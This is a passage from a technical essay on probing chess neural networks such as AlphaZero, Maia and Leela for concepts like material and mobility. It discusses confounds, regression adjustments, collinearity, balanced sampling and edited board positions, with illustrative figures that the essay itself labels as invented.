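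| Material and a noisy reading of mobility | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| A noisy reading of mobility only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Mobility only | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

When the layer encodes material exactly, as in the first three rows, the score after removal equals the incremental R². Dividing that score by 0.64 gives the partial R². In the last two rows the layer has a single activation, which correlates with material, so LEACE deletes it. A network that computes mobility perfectly then gets the same score as one that computes only material.

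The difference arises because partialling uses the exact material count from the board, while removal uses only information in the layer. Removal therefore tests whether a linear probe can still read mobility after everything in the layer that covaries with material is gone.

Removal can also test whether the network uses material, which partialling the label cannot do. But LEACE removes mobility along with material, so if the network's preferred moves change when it runs on the edited activations, either loss could be the cause.

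## Regression with several concepts at once

A researcher who suspects a mobility probe of reading material might put both concepts into the same regression. Whether this helps depends on which side of the equation they go on, and three quite different regressions fit the description:

| Regression | What it predicts | What it predicts from | Are other concepts held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint probe | Many concepts | Activations | No |
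| Activation regression | Each activation | Many concepts | Yes |
| Value regression | The network's estimate of the result | Many concepts | Yes |

Chess figures without a named source are again invented.

### Many concepts as targets

A joint probe predicts material, mobility, space and king safety together from one layer. Let Z be the table of activations and C a table with one column for each concept, all with their means subtracted. Least squares then gives the weights

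W = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹ZᵀC.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, write the same solution in terms of covariances. Each column of W depends only on the activations and the matching column of C. Mobility therefore gets the same weights whether the researcher fits it alone or with 92 other Stockfish concepts.

An L1 penalty doesn't change this, because it is a sum over individual weights. The minimisation still splits into a separate problem for each concept, as long as each keeps its own penalty strength. McGrath and colleagues fitted their probes one concept at a time, and fitting them jointly would have given the same result. For a layer that encodes only material, a joint probe predicts material perfectly and still predicts mobility as 0.6 × material, with an R² of 0.36.

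Joint fitting makes a difference only if something links the columns, such as a hidden layer that all the concepts share or the penalty Erogullari and colleagues used to make concept directions perpendicular.

### Many concepts as predictors

The activation regression reverses the equation. For each activation z, the researcher fits

z = a₁ × material + a₂ × mobility + a₃ × space + a₄ × king safety + error.

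Here a₂ is the change in the activation per unit of mobility when the other three concepts stay the same. If a layer encodes only material, a₂ is zero for every activation, so the false detection disappears. Neuroscientists call this kind of regression an encoding model and a probe a decoding model.

They also use a method called variance partitioning to divide what the predictors explain. *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance* (2025), which predicts brain activity from features of speech, gives the formulas for two sets of predictors. For material and mobility they are

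unique to mobility = R²(material, mobility) − R²(material)

shared = R²(material) + R²(mobility) − R²(material, mobility).

The unique part is an incremental R², as in the section on partialling, except that the regression now predicts an activation. With a correlation of 0.6 between the concepts, three different activations would give these results:

| What the activation contains | R², material | R², mobility | R², both | Unique to material | Unique to mobility | Shared |
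|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material and noise | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Material + mobility | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Mobility − 0.6 × material | 0 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.00 | −0.36 |

The shared part in the top row is 0.23 even though the activation does not encode mobility. The shared part is the variance that either concept could predict on its own, so it is not evidence that the activation encodes both.

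The shared part in the bottom row is negative, so it can't be a real share of variance. Material is uncorrelated with this activation, but adding it to the regression improves the prediction because it cancels the part of mobility that isn't in the activation. Statisticians call this suppression. *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that suppression can inflate the joint score and therefore the variance that seems unique to one predictor.

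Another way to isolate the unique part is to first remove the competing predictor from both sides of the regression. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) does this with brain scans and two sets of language features. An R² computed on the residuals is a partial R². For mobility in the middle row, the partial R² is 1.00, while the unique part is 0.20. A researcher has to convert the 1.00 to 0.20 before subtracting it from the total R².

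Some researchers prefer to divide the shared variance among the predictors. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) predicts brain activity from about 6,700 features of a language model, which are so correlated that they amount to roughly 1,200 independent dimensions. About 22 per cent of the variance is shared between groups of features, and the study uses Shapley values as an alternative to the simple partition. A predictor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to R² over all the orders in which the predictors could enter the regression.

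This makes a confound harder to detect. In the top row, mobility adds 0.23 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its Shapley value is about 0.12. An activation that contains only material and noise would count as partly encoding mobility.

### Where the activation regression goes wrong

Holding material fixed works only if the researcher's version of material matches the network's. In the earlier example, the pawn difference correlates at 0.5 with material and not at all with mobility. If an activation counts pieces but not pawns, a regression on Stockfish's material and mobility, without a separate pawn count, gives mobility a standardised weight of 0.27. The activation contains no information about how freely the pieces can move, but mobility is uncorrelated with the pawn difference, so it helps correct for the pawns included in the material score. Adding the pawn difference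 to the regression reduces the weight to zero.

The results for individual activations can also be hard to combine across a layer. In the earlier example of a network that stores mobility as 64 separate contributions, mobility explains only 1/64 (1.6 per cent) of the variance of each activation. With 100,000 positions, a significance test would easily detect an effect of this size, but a researcher looking for activations that mostly encode mobility would find none.

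For this reason, the activation regression can't replace a probe. It shows which activations vary with mobility when the listed concepts are held fixed. Measuring how accurately the whole layer encodes mobility requires a probe, combined with one of the adjustments in the section on partialling.

### Probe weights and activation patterns

An activation can get a large probe weight without encoding the concept, so inspecting the weights can't replace the activation regression. In the simplest example from Haufe and colleagues, one sensor records a brain signal plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, so the weights are 1 and −1. The heartbeat sensor's weight is as large in magnitude as the other sensor's, though it records none of the signal.

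The same thing can happen in a chess network. If one activation equals mobility + material and another equals material, a perfect mobility probe has weights of 1 and −1. The second activation contributes only by cancelling the material in the first.

A linear classifier can give an uninformative channel more weight than an informative one. Haufe and colleagues constructed two classes of data whose averages differ in one channel but not in the other. The informative channel correlates with the class at 0.83 and the uninformative one at 0.04. The best linear classifier reaches a correlation of 0.92 by giving the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one. The noise in the two channels is correlated, so the classifier can use the uninformative channel to cancel noise in the informative one.

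They distinguish these weights, which they call a filter, from the pattern that a signal leaves in the data. The pattern is what the activation regression estimates. It is also possible to calculate it from the filters:

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹.

W contains the probe weights, Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the activations, Σₛ is the covariance matrix of the probes' outputs, and each column of A is the pattern for one concept.

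For a single concept and an ordinary least squares probe, the result is proportional to the covariance between each activation and the concept. This corrects the heartbeat example, but not the chess example if mobility and material are correlated. If their correlation is 0.6, the two activations have covariances of 1.6 and 0.6 with mobility. The second activation carries only material, but it still appears to carry mobility.

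Although fitting the probes for both concepts jointly changes nothing, converting them to patterns jointly solves this problem by holding the other concept fixed. The pattern for mobility is then (1, 0) and the pattern for material is (1, 1), which match what the two activations contain.

The conversion fails when one probe's output is an exact combination of the others. In a layer that encodes only material, the mobility probe's output is 0.6 times the material probe's output, so Σₛ has no inverse and the formula gives no answer. A researcher can use the engine's values for the two concepts instead of the probe outputs, which leads back to the activation regression. Haufe and colleagues warn more generally that most of the methods they discuss can't separate collinear signals.

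They also simulated a classification task with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10 per cent of the data and a distractor 60 per cent. The table gives the average correlation between the true pattern and the weights of a logistic regression:

| Type of regression | Correlation of raw weights with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.44 |
| L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| L2 penalty | 0.76 |

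After conversion to patterns, the correlations were all between 0.96 and 0.99. The penalties helped, but the penalised weights were still a poor guide to where the signal was. A filter with few non-zero weights can extract a signal that is spread over many channels. This is another reason to doubt that the sparse probes of McGrath and colleagues show specialised parts of AlphaZero's network.

### The value regression for AlphaZero

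In the AlphaZero study, McGrath and colleagues also used several concepts together as predictors in a regression, but they predicted the network's value output rather than its activations. This output is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the game's result for the side to move. The predictors were six Stockfish terms: material, imbalance, king safety, mobility, space and threats. The threats term scores attacks on pieces, such as undefended ones.

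They used the difference between the two sides for each term, blended by game phase, and divided it by its standard deviation so that the weights would be comparable. The formula was

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₆c₆ + b),

where the c's are the six terms. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the network's own value output ends with the same function. A weight of 0.5 means that a lead of one standard deviation raises the predicted value from 0 to 0.46 in a level position. In a position that is nearly won, it might raise the value only from 0.96 to 0.99.

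McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that minimised the average absolute error on 100,000 positions, and kept 30,000 more for testing. They repeated the regression for versions of the network saved at different points during its million training steps.

They avoided squared error because it had systematically underestimated the values of the pieces in a simpler regression, where the only predictors were the differences in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Exchanges may be part of the reason. A player who has just captured a queen is a queen ahead until the opponent recaptures, but a network that accounts for the recapture will evaluate the position as much closer to even. Squared error penalizes such large errors heavily, which pulls the queen's weight down.

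In the regression with six terms, material began to gain weight at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps, around the time that probes began to predict many of these concepts accurately. Space gained weight late, and its weight stayed comparatively low. Imbalance had a small negative weight, and McGrath and colleagues call its contribution negligible.

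The order of these changes is more reliable than the sizes of the weights. Every version of the network was tested on the same positions, so the correlations among the six terms stayed the same, and any change in the weights had to come from the network's value output. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, provides some independent support. Before seeing the other results, he looked at random samples of 100 games between successive versions. He judged that the network evaluated material only crudely at 16,000 steps but well at 32,000, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

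But a rising weight for mobility doesn't necessarily mean that mobility had begun to affect the network's evaluation. In the piece regression, piece values approached the usual ones only after 128,000 steps. Until then, the network weighted material differently from Stockfish, and other terms could have absorbed some of the difference. If the network's evaluation at some stage had reflected pieces but not pawns, mobility would have gained weight for the same reason as in the example above.

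McGrath and colleagues describe material as beginning "to be used" at 16,000 steps, but the regression shows only that the material term helps predict the value.

### Collinearity and reversed signs

With a single predictor, a positive weight in a linear model means that the feature and the signal rise together, and a negative weight means that one falls as the other rises. *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology* describes this simplest reading of the weights, but it can be wrong with several predictors. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) warn in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that such readings can mislead when the predictors are correlated or the regression has a penalty.

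Collinearity is correlation among the predictors that is strong enough to make their separate weights unstable. The usual measure is the variance inflation factor,

VIF = 1 / (1 − R²ⱼ),

where R²ⱼ is the score of a regression that predicts predictor j from all the others. If the other five terms predict imbalance with an R² of 0.8, its VIF is 1 / 0.2 = 5. The sampling variance of its weight is then five times as large as it would be with uncorrelated predictors, and its standard error is about 2.2 times as large.

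With 100,000 positions, the standard errors stay small even when the concepts are collinear. In an ordinary least squares regression that explains half of the variance, the standard error of a standardised weight would be about 0.002 without collinearity and 0.005 with a VIF of 5. McGrath and colleagues used a different loss and a tanh, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a small negative weight could easily be too large to be due to sampling error, and interpreting it is harder than ruling out that error.

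Take two engine terms, A and B, which correlate with the network's value at 0.7 and 0.5 and with each other at 0.8. For two predictors, the standardised weights are

weight of A = (0.7 − 0.5 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.30 / 0.36 ≈ 0.83

weight of B = (0.5 − 0.7 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = −0.06 / 0.36 ≈ −0.17.

Positions with a higher B have higher values on average because B is correlated with A, but B still gets a negative weight. If B were related to the value only through A, its correlation with the value would be 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The actual correlation is a little lower, so among positions with the same A, those with a higher B have slightly lower values.

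The calculation is correct. The correlation describes the relationship across all positions, while the weight is for positions with equal A. But the weight depends heavily on the sample. If A and B correlated at 0.7 instead of 0.8, with everything else the same, B's weight would be +0.02. Adding B also barely improves the prediction, raising R² from 0.49 with A alone to 0.50.

Correlated terms can also make each other look unimportant without any change of sign. Suppose that mobility and space each correlate with the value at 0.5, and with each other at 0.83, as in Slater's old figure. Each then gets a weight of only 0.27, and dropping either from the regression lowers R² by 0.02. The low weight of space in AlphaZero's value regression might mean that the network makes little use of space, or that mobility and the other terms already account for most of what space would predict.

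### What the imbalance weight could mean

Most captures change both imbalance and material, and this overlap can reverse the sign of a regression weight. If imbalance alone correlates positively with AlphaZero's value, its negative weight in the regression could be correcting for material. For example, Stockfish's material term might overstate some advantages compared with AlphaZero's value. If imbalance tends to be high in those positions, a negative weight on it would improve the prediction.

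AlphaZero may also put a slightly lower value than Stockfish does on the combinations of pieces that the imbalance term rewards. McGrath and colleagues mention earlier analysis of AlphaZero's games that suggested such a difference. They also found that probes predicted imbalance less accurately in later layers than in earlier ones, and they suggest that the network uses imbalance as an intermediate step and doesn't pass it on in linear form. That would fit a weight near zero but does not explain a negative one.

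The regression leaves out Stockfish's scores for pawn structure, passed pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, which are another candidate. If any of these affects the value and is correlated with imbalance, the imbalance weight will include part of its effect.

McGrath and colleagues describe the regression without giving the correlations among the six terms or the accuracy of the predictions, so there is no way to choose between these explanations. Some simple calculations would narrow them down. If imbalance on its own correlates negatively with the value, collinearity didn't reverse the sign. If its weight turns positive when the regression leaves out material, the overlap with material caused the negative sign. Adding the six omitted terms would show how much they matter.

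### The concept graph of Schut and colleagues

In a later study of AlphaZero, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used regression to relate concepts to one another. They searched the network for chess ideas that human players don't already know and taught some to four grandmasters. To help interpret a new concept, they drew a graph connecting it to familiar ones, including Stockfish's terms.

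Each concept in the graph is a direction in the activations. For a Stockfish term, the researchers took 30,000 positions from human games and used the 5 per cent with the highest scores as examples and the rest as counterexamples. They looked for a vector with the smallest L1 norm that gives every example at least as high a score as the counterexamples paired with it. They found the new concepts by comparing the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones.

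To draw the graph, Schut and colleagues regressed each concept's score on the scores of all the other concepts, with a penalty on the squared weights. They drew an arrow from concept A to concept B if A's weight in the regression for B was significant at the 5 per cent level. This method controls for the other concepts, which a graph of simple correlations would not.

The regression, though, controls for the network's activations along each concept's vector, not the value Stockfish calculates. The positions with the highest mobility scores probably tend to have extra pieces too, so the mobility vector may be partly a material vector. An arrow from mobility to a new concept could then partly reflect material, even with the material vector in the regression. Schut and colleagues kept only human concepts whose vectors ordered more than 90 per cent of pairs correctly, but a vector that relies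 on a correlate can also reach that accuracy.

Collinearity is also severe in this graph. Schut and colleagues removed concepts that correlated above 0.99 with another concept, which cut the number from 1,371 to 791. Two concepts that correlate at just under 0.99 can both remain, and each then has a VIF of about 50 or more. Each regression had about 790 predictors and used samples of only 2,000 positions, so unstable weights are a much greater danger here than in the value regression.

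The finished graph has 180,609 of the 625,681 possible arrows, or 29 per cent. Testing every possible arrow at the 5 per cent level would produce up to about 31,000 by chance, or one in six of those found. That estimate assumes the tests are accurate, which is doubtful because the penalty deliberately biases the weights towards zero.

The directions of the arrows also need care. In an ordinary regression without a penalty, the weight of A in predicting B always has the same sign as the weight of B in predicting A, given the same positions and other predictors. Yet one new concept has a positive arrow to White's space and a negative arrow from space. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves plans to gain space, which are easier when a player starts with little of it. That is plausible, and the plans in their example positions do gain space, but the penalty could also produce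 the opposite signs. The two arrows may also rest on different scores, because Schut and colleagues scored every concept both on single positions from human games and along sequences of moves from AlphaZero's games.

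## Sampling real positions so that concepts are balanced

In balanced sampling, the researcher chooses or weights real positions so that material, game phase and other correlates have the same distribution at every value of the target concept. A probe that reads only those correlates should then score zero. The regressions and adjustments described earlier instead use an ordinary sample and are meant to correct for its correlations afterwards. As before, chess figures without a named source are invented.

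### Equal classes, unequal material

Chess studies often call a dataset balanced when it has as many positive as negative examples of a yes/no concept. Equal counts don't remove the concept's correlations with other concepts. For example, McGrath and colleagues probe for whether one side can capture the other's queen. So do *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* and *Playing Dumb* by Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), which studies Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves. Every positive example must contain a queen to capture, while many negative examples are endgames without queens.

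Suppose 100,000 positions divide as follows, from the viewpoint of the player to move:

| Material | Can capture the queen | Cannot | Cannot, after class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have a queen, other material level | 900 | 48,000 | 980 |
| Both have a queen, other material unequal | 600 | 9,800 | 200 |
| Only the opponent has a queen | 500 | 200 | 4 |
| The opponent has no queen | 0 | 40,000 | 816 |
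| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2,000 |

Class balancing keeps all 2,000 positives and draws 2,000 negatives at random. The mix of negatives stays the same, so material and game phase differ between the classes as much as before. A probe that detected only the row, and nothing about attacks, would be most accurate if it output "yes" for the two middle rows and "no" for the others. It would be right in 2,896 of the 4,000 positions, or 72 per cent, which is 0.45 on McGrath and colleagues' scale.

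*Maia-2* (2024), the paper that introduced the network, balances the classes for training but tests on the natural mix. It uses macro F1, which scores each class by combining the share of the probe's answers that are right with the share of that class's examples it finds, then averages across classes. The same row-reading probe would score 0.55, while a probe that always answered "no" would score 0.49. Testing on the natural mix lowers the shortcut's score, but material still differs between the classes.

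### Four ways to balance the correlates

Exact matching on piece counts takes three steps:

1. Assign each game to the training, validation or test set.
2. Within each set, group the positions by the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens on each side, which makes ten counts.
3. In each group, keep as many positives and negatives as the smaller class has, choosing at random.

If we treat the four rows of the table as the groups, matching keeps 900, 600, 200 and 0 positions of each class. That leaves 1,700 positives and 1,700 negatives, and detecting the row is now right only half the time. Matching has to start from the full 100,000 positions, because balancing the classes first and then matching would leave only 1,104 of each.

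In all 300 lost positives, only the opponent has a queen. Many are halfway through a queen exchange, before the recapture. Players who are a queen down and can't recapture usually resign, so there are few negatives to match these positives with. Matching therefore changes the kinds of queen capture in the sample as well as their number.

The ten counts divide positions much more finely than four rows, and any group with only one class drops out of the sample. The counts also determine the game phase, but they don't fully determine Stockfish's material score, which depends partly on the position.

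Stratifying by phase is coarser and loses fewer positions. *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2024) describes the eight piece-count bands that Stockfish's newer neural network uses, each covering about four counts. A researcher can take equal numbers of positives and negatives within each band, though a band where the concept almost never occurs will contribute very few positions.

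A numerical concept has no classes to equalise, but the researcher can calculate R² separately in each band, using that band's own mean. In the earlier example, White's mobility averaged 120 in middlegames and 40 in endgames, with a standard deviation of 20 in each. A probe that reads only the phase has an R² of 0.80 on the whole sample and 0 within each half. This method discards no positions, although the phase still varies a little within a band.

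Pairing suits numerical concepts better when material is the main suspected confound. The researcher pairs positions from different games that have the same ten piece counts, then trains the probe to predict the difference in mobility from the difference in activations. Anything that depends only on the counts cancels, including nonlinear effects that a linear adjustment misses. With the noisy reading of mobility from earlier sections, the R² on such pairs is 0.39, the same as the partial R². The pairing is easy to check, because both positions in every pair must have identical counts. Positions whose counts occur in no other game have to be dropped.

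Weighting the negatives keeps all the positives. In the table, each negative gets a weight equal to the number of positives in its row divided by the number of negatives. That is about 0.02 when other material is level, 0.06 when it is unequal, 2.5 when only the opponent has a queen, and 0 when the opponent has none. The weighted negatives then add up to 900, 600, 500 and 0, which matches the positives in each row. The test score needs the same kind of weights.

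The drawback is that a few positions count for a lot. The 200 negatives where only the opponent has a queen carry a quarter of the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which comes to about 3,070 here, from 58,000 negatives with a weight above zero.

### Checking the balance

Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, recommend running the main analysis on the confound alone. For chess, this means training the same type of probe, with the same data split, to predict the concept from the piece counts. This probe should do no better or worse than guessing.

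Their example shows how a balanced design can fail. An experiment has four runs, each with two conditions, A and B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. The measurement is 10 for whichever condition comes first and 20 for the other. Both conditions average 15, so a standard t-test finds no difference. But a classifier trained on any three runs and tested on the remaining one gets every answer wrong. If A comes first in the test run, B comes first in two of the three training runs, so the classifier learns to associate A with the higher number.

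Matching chess positions before splitting them into training and test sets risks the same problem. Suppose one set of pieces occurs in just one positive and one negative position. If the positive goes into the training set and the negative into the test set, a probe that associates those pieces with "yes" will get the test position wrong. Splitting the games first and matching positions within each set avoids this.

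### Narrower ranges and remaining correlates

Selecting positions with equal piece counts also reduces the variation in mobility, which lowers R² even if the probe is just as accurate. In the earlier sample with many lopsided positions, the freedom of the pieces contributed a standard deviation of 50 to the mobility difference and extra pieces contributed 45, so the variance was 50² + 45² = 4,525. If the probe's average squared error is 900, its R² is 0.80. Among positions with equal piece counts, the variance is only 2,500, and the same error gives an R² of 0.64.

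A drop in R² from 0.80 to 0.64 after balancing doesn't show that the probe was relying on material, because balancing can also lower R² by reducing the variance in mobility. Reporting the squared error alongside R² helps to separate the two explanations. Keeping only positions with very high or very low mobility has the opposite effect, since it increases the variance and raises R².

Correlated concepts that the researcher didn't match on remain confounds, and can predict the probed concept better than before. Suppose mobility correlates at 0.6 with material and 0.5 with space, and material and space are uncorrelated. A mobility probe that reads only space has an R² of 0.25 on the whole sample. Fixing material removes 36 per cent of the variance in mobility, so the same probe's R² rises to 0.25 / 0.64 = 0.39. Matching on space as well would fix this, but every additional variable splits the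 groups further and leaves more positions without a match.

### Selecting positions by their evaluation

A researcher who wants level positions might select those that an engine evaluates as equal. That is very different from selecting level material. Stockfish's static evaluation is a sum, so we can write

total = material + everything else.

If every sampled position has a total score of zero, the other terms sum to minus the material score. That sum and the material score then have a correlation of −1 in the sample, even if they were unrelated in the original games.

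Allowing a small margin around zero barely helps. Suppose that material and the sum of the other terms are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 2 pawns and 1 pawn. Among positions whose total is within half a pawn of zero, the correlation between the two is about −0.95. The effect on individual terms is smaller. If mobility accounts for half of the variance of the other terms' sum, its correlation with material falls from 0 to −0.67 when the total is zero. A probe that uses only material would then score an R² of 0.44 for mobility, so the selection has created a confound.

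Material and mobility may be positively correlated in ordinary games, and this selection could then weaken, cancel or reverse that correlation. Engines also normally search ahead before giving a score. The searched score includes tactics that the static terms miss, so the induced correlation will be weaker than in the formula.

Puzzle collections probably have a similar bias because they contain many sacrifices. When the solver is behind in material, the winning move must rely on something else, often the opponent's exposed king.

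Test suites are also hand-picked. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* takes its example concepts from one such suite, the STS dataset. If the compilers of a suite want positions where one strategic move is clearly best, they will tend to avoid positions where a large material lead makes many moves equally good.

Jiao and colleagues select for blunders. Their dataset contains 1,147,280 positions in which Maia-2 blunders when imitating weak players but finds the best move when imitating stronger ones. A blunder is a move that lowers the player's winning probability by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move. They convert an engine score of x hundredths of a pawn into a winning probability with

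1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368x)).

By this formula, a move is a blunder if it loses about 1.1 pawns from an equal position, or about 4.7 pawns when the player is 10 pawns ahead. If even the best move leaves the player more than about 6 pawns behind, no move can be a blunder, because the winning probability is already under 10 per cent. The rule therefore favours positions that are not too far from equal, which should produce a milder version of the same negative correlation. The dataset also has an unusual mix of concepts. In 93.6 per cent of its positions, Maia-2 fails to handle at least one of the probed concepts at low skill but handles it correctly at high skill.

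### Evidence from brain research

Brain researchers call this kind of balancing counterbalancing, and their results are a reason not to do it by discarding data. When predicting gender from brain scans, Snoek and colleagues also tried removing people until gender and brain size were roughly uncorrelated. This left 117 of the 217 people for the grey-matter analysis and 131 for white matter. Many of the predictions improved, especially for grey matter, even though having less data and no help from brain size should have made them worse.

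Simulations suggested that balancing raised the score because the examples it discarded were mostly hard cases. In one case, chosen because the effect was large, the score rose from 0.59 to 0.80. The original classifier had been wrong about 75 per cent of the discarded examples, but only 20 per cent of the retained ones. Snoek and colleagues concluded that, of the methods they tested, only regression adjustment within each training set controls for confounds properly.

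That may be too pessimistic for chess, because in their simulations balancing beat the uncorrected analysis only when the brain data contained little information about the confound, and chess networks almost certainly encode material well. A researcher can test for the problem by comparing the original probe's errors on the kept and discarded positions.

A smaller sample can also hide a real effect. In *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022) tried balancing sex and recruitment site by discarding people. They lost roughly 100 to 250 training examples, and their main result was no longer statistically significant. They got better results by repeating examples from the smaller groups, in the training data only.

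Chess researchers can usually discard positions and still have enough, since 100,000 games at 80 positions each contain 8 million. The loss matters mainly when a concept is rare or the matching is fine. Even then, the result shouldn't depend on which negatives were kept. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* addresses this by repeating its analysis on 100 random subsamples, each balanced for response direction and task rule.

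### How chess studies choose their positions

The main probing studies differ a good deal in where their positions come from:

| Study | Source of positions | Classes for yes/no concepts | Data split |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrath and colleagues | Human games from ChessBase | Equal | Separate training, validation and test positions |
| *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* | Games between versions of its own networks | 250,000 of each | 80% training, 20% validation |
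| Pálsson and Björnsson | One million positions from rated Lichess games | Larger class reduced | Cross-validation over five splits |
| Jiao and colleagues | Lichess positions selected for blunders | Up to 5,000 of each | 70% training, 10% validation, 20% test |

None of the studies in the table describes balancing material or phase between the classes. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) could do so most easily, because their networks can keep playing until there are enough matching positions for every set of pieces. They already sample from many versions of the networks and add noise to the moves, so that the data doesn't favour the networks under test. But noisy play probably produces more lopsided positions, which would strengthen the correlation between material and mobility.

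Even removing duplicate positions changes the balance of concepts. The starting position occurs in nearly all of McGrath and colleagues' 100,000 games, but at most once after they remove duplicates. Other common opening positions, where material is usually equal, also become rarer.

### Splitting by game

Consecutive positions in a game are so similar that AlphaZero's training used at most 30 positions per game on average. McGrath and colleagues split their probe data by position instead of by game, and their training set for each numerical concept averaged one position per game. If the number per game varies randomly around that average, about 63 per cent of test positions share a game with a training position (1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63).

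Most of these pairs are far apart in the game. With 80 positions per game, only about 5 per cent of test positions have a training position within two half-moves (one turn by each player). Even if the probe made no errors on that 5 per cent, an R² of 0.60 would rise only to 0.62.

Rare yes/no concepts are more worrying, because McGrath and colleagues may have used nearly all of the positive examples in their games. Suppose a pin lasts for three half-moves and all three positions enter the data. If the data were split in the same proportions as for numerical concepts and one of these positions were in the test set, each of the other two would have a 62.5 per cent chance of being in the training set, and there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one was. The probe could then score well by recognising particular pins it had trained on.

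Hammersborg and Strümke sampled 10 per cent of the positions in their self-play games. If each game had 40 positions, about 96 per cent of validation positions would come from the same game as a training position, before class balancing removes some positions.

Taking several positions from the same game also makes averages less precise. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* takes 10 per cent of the positions from each game it selects, until it has 10,000. At 120 positions per game, the sample could come from only about 830 games, with 12 positions from each. If a concept's values within a game correlate at 0.5, the average over those 10,000 positions is only as precise as an average over about 1,540 independent positions (10,000 / (1 + 11 × 0.5)). Taking one position per game would remove this problem, and the source has 2.5 million games.

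## Building positions in which the concepts vary independently

Matching can only use positions that players have reached. If a collection has too few positions in which the side with less material has the more mobile pieces, a researcher can build some. The goal is a decorrelated dataset, in which the target concept and its correlates vary independently. No chess study appears to have tested probes for Stockfish's concepts in this way, so the evidence comes from related experiments. Chess figures without a named source are invented or calculated from pleco's formulas.

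### Editing one feature of a real board

The simplest method is to change a real position as little as possible. If a white rook has 3 available squares and the researcher moves it to a square where it has 10, pleco's middlegame score for the rook rises from −10 to 32. The piece counts stay the same, so a probe that depends only on those counts gives the same output for both boards.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, describes a procedure for making such edits automatically. The aim was to study how Leela Chess Zero's network looks ahead, which required pairs of similar boards with different best moves:

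1. Generate candidates by removing a pawn, adding a pawn to an empty square, or moving another piece to an empty square.
2. Keep the valid positions in which the original best move is still legal but much less attractive to the network. The position must also be slightly worse for the player, without a drastic change in the network's other move preferences.
3. Choose the candidate that least changes the move preferences of a weaker network.

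For a mobility probe, the second step could instead require mobility to change by a set amount while material, space and king safety stay almost constant. This check is necessary because moving one piece can change several concepts. For instance, the rook might now attack a square next to the black king. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) reports that small edits to 25 puzzles, such as shifting a king or pawn, changed a language model's chosen move in 96 per cent of the variants. Many of those changes may have been correct, since the edits weren't meant to preserve the solution.

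Edited positions are also harder to use with AlphaZero, because its input includes the seven previous boards as well as the current one. An edited board has no such history, and making the same edit to all eight boards could imply illegal moves. Cruz avoided this problem by using a version of Leela that takes only the current board as input.

Researchers can also produce similar boards by changing a move in a line of play. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to explain why one move was better than another. Each explanation was a rule that a computer could check, such as "Black has a pawn on d6", and was supposed to be true after the better move and false after the worse one. To catch rules that relied on irrelevant differences, they built "nearby negatives" by following the better move's line of play and then substituting a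 weaker move that lost the advantage.

One model's rule required only that each side have a queen and at least one rook. It fitted the examples the model had been given but was also true of every nearby negative. Press and Golubev scored each rule by its lowest accuracy on the positives, the ordinary negatives and the nearby negatives. When eight models proposed rules directly, their average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. Chess probes could be scored the same way, since an average over all test boards can hide a complete failure on one group.

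### Crossing two features

A two-by-two design uses four versions of each board, one for every combination of two features. Suppose White's rook has either 10 squares or 3, and White is either level on material or two pawns down. Let A, B, C and D be a probe's outputs:

| | Material level | Two pawns down |
|---|---|---|
| Rook has 10 squares | A | B |
| Rook has 3 squares | C | D |

The effect of mobility on the probe's output is the average of A − C and B − D, and the effect of material is the average of A − B and C − D. If the probe responds to only one of these concepts, the effect of the other is zero. The interaction, A − B − C + D, shows whether the rook's mobility affects the output more when material is level.

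Pawns are convenient to remove because pleco's mobility sum excludes them, although the researcher must check that the missing pawns weren't blocking a piece or guarding a relevant square. But a probe might track the number of pieces without counting pawns, so the researcher should also run the design with an extra piece. In pleco's middlegame table, a rook's mobility score crosses zero somewhere between 3 and 6 available squares, so an extra rook with about that many squares hardly changes the mobility sum. The same rook would add between 55 and 112 points in an endgame, so this works only for middlegames.

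### Knight forks in Maia-3

The closest published example in a chess network concerns knight forks, in which a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. Litman (2026), in *Fork around and find out part 1*, took 500 forks of a king and queen from Lichess games. The network was the smallest version of Maia-3, which imitates human players. Its eight blocks, numbered 0 to 7, each begin with an attention layer that moves information between squares.

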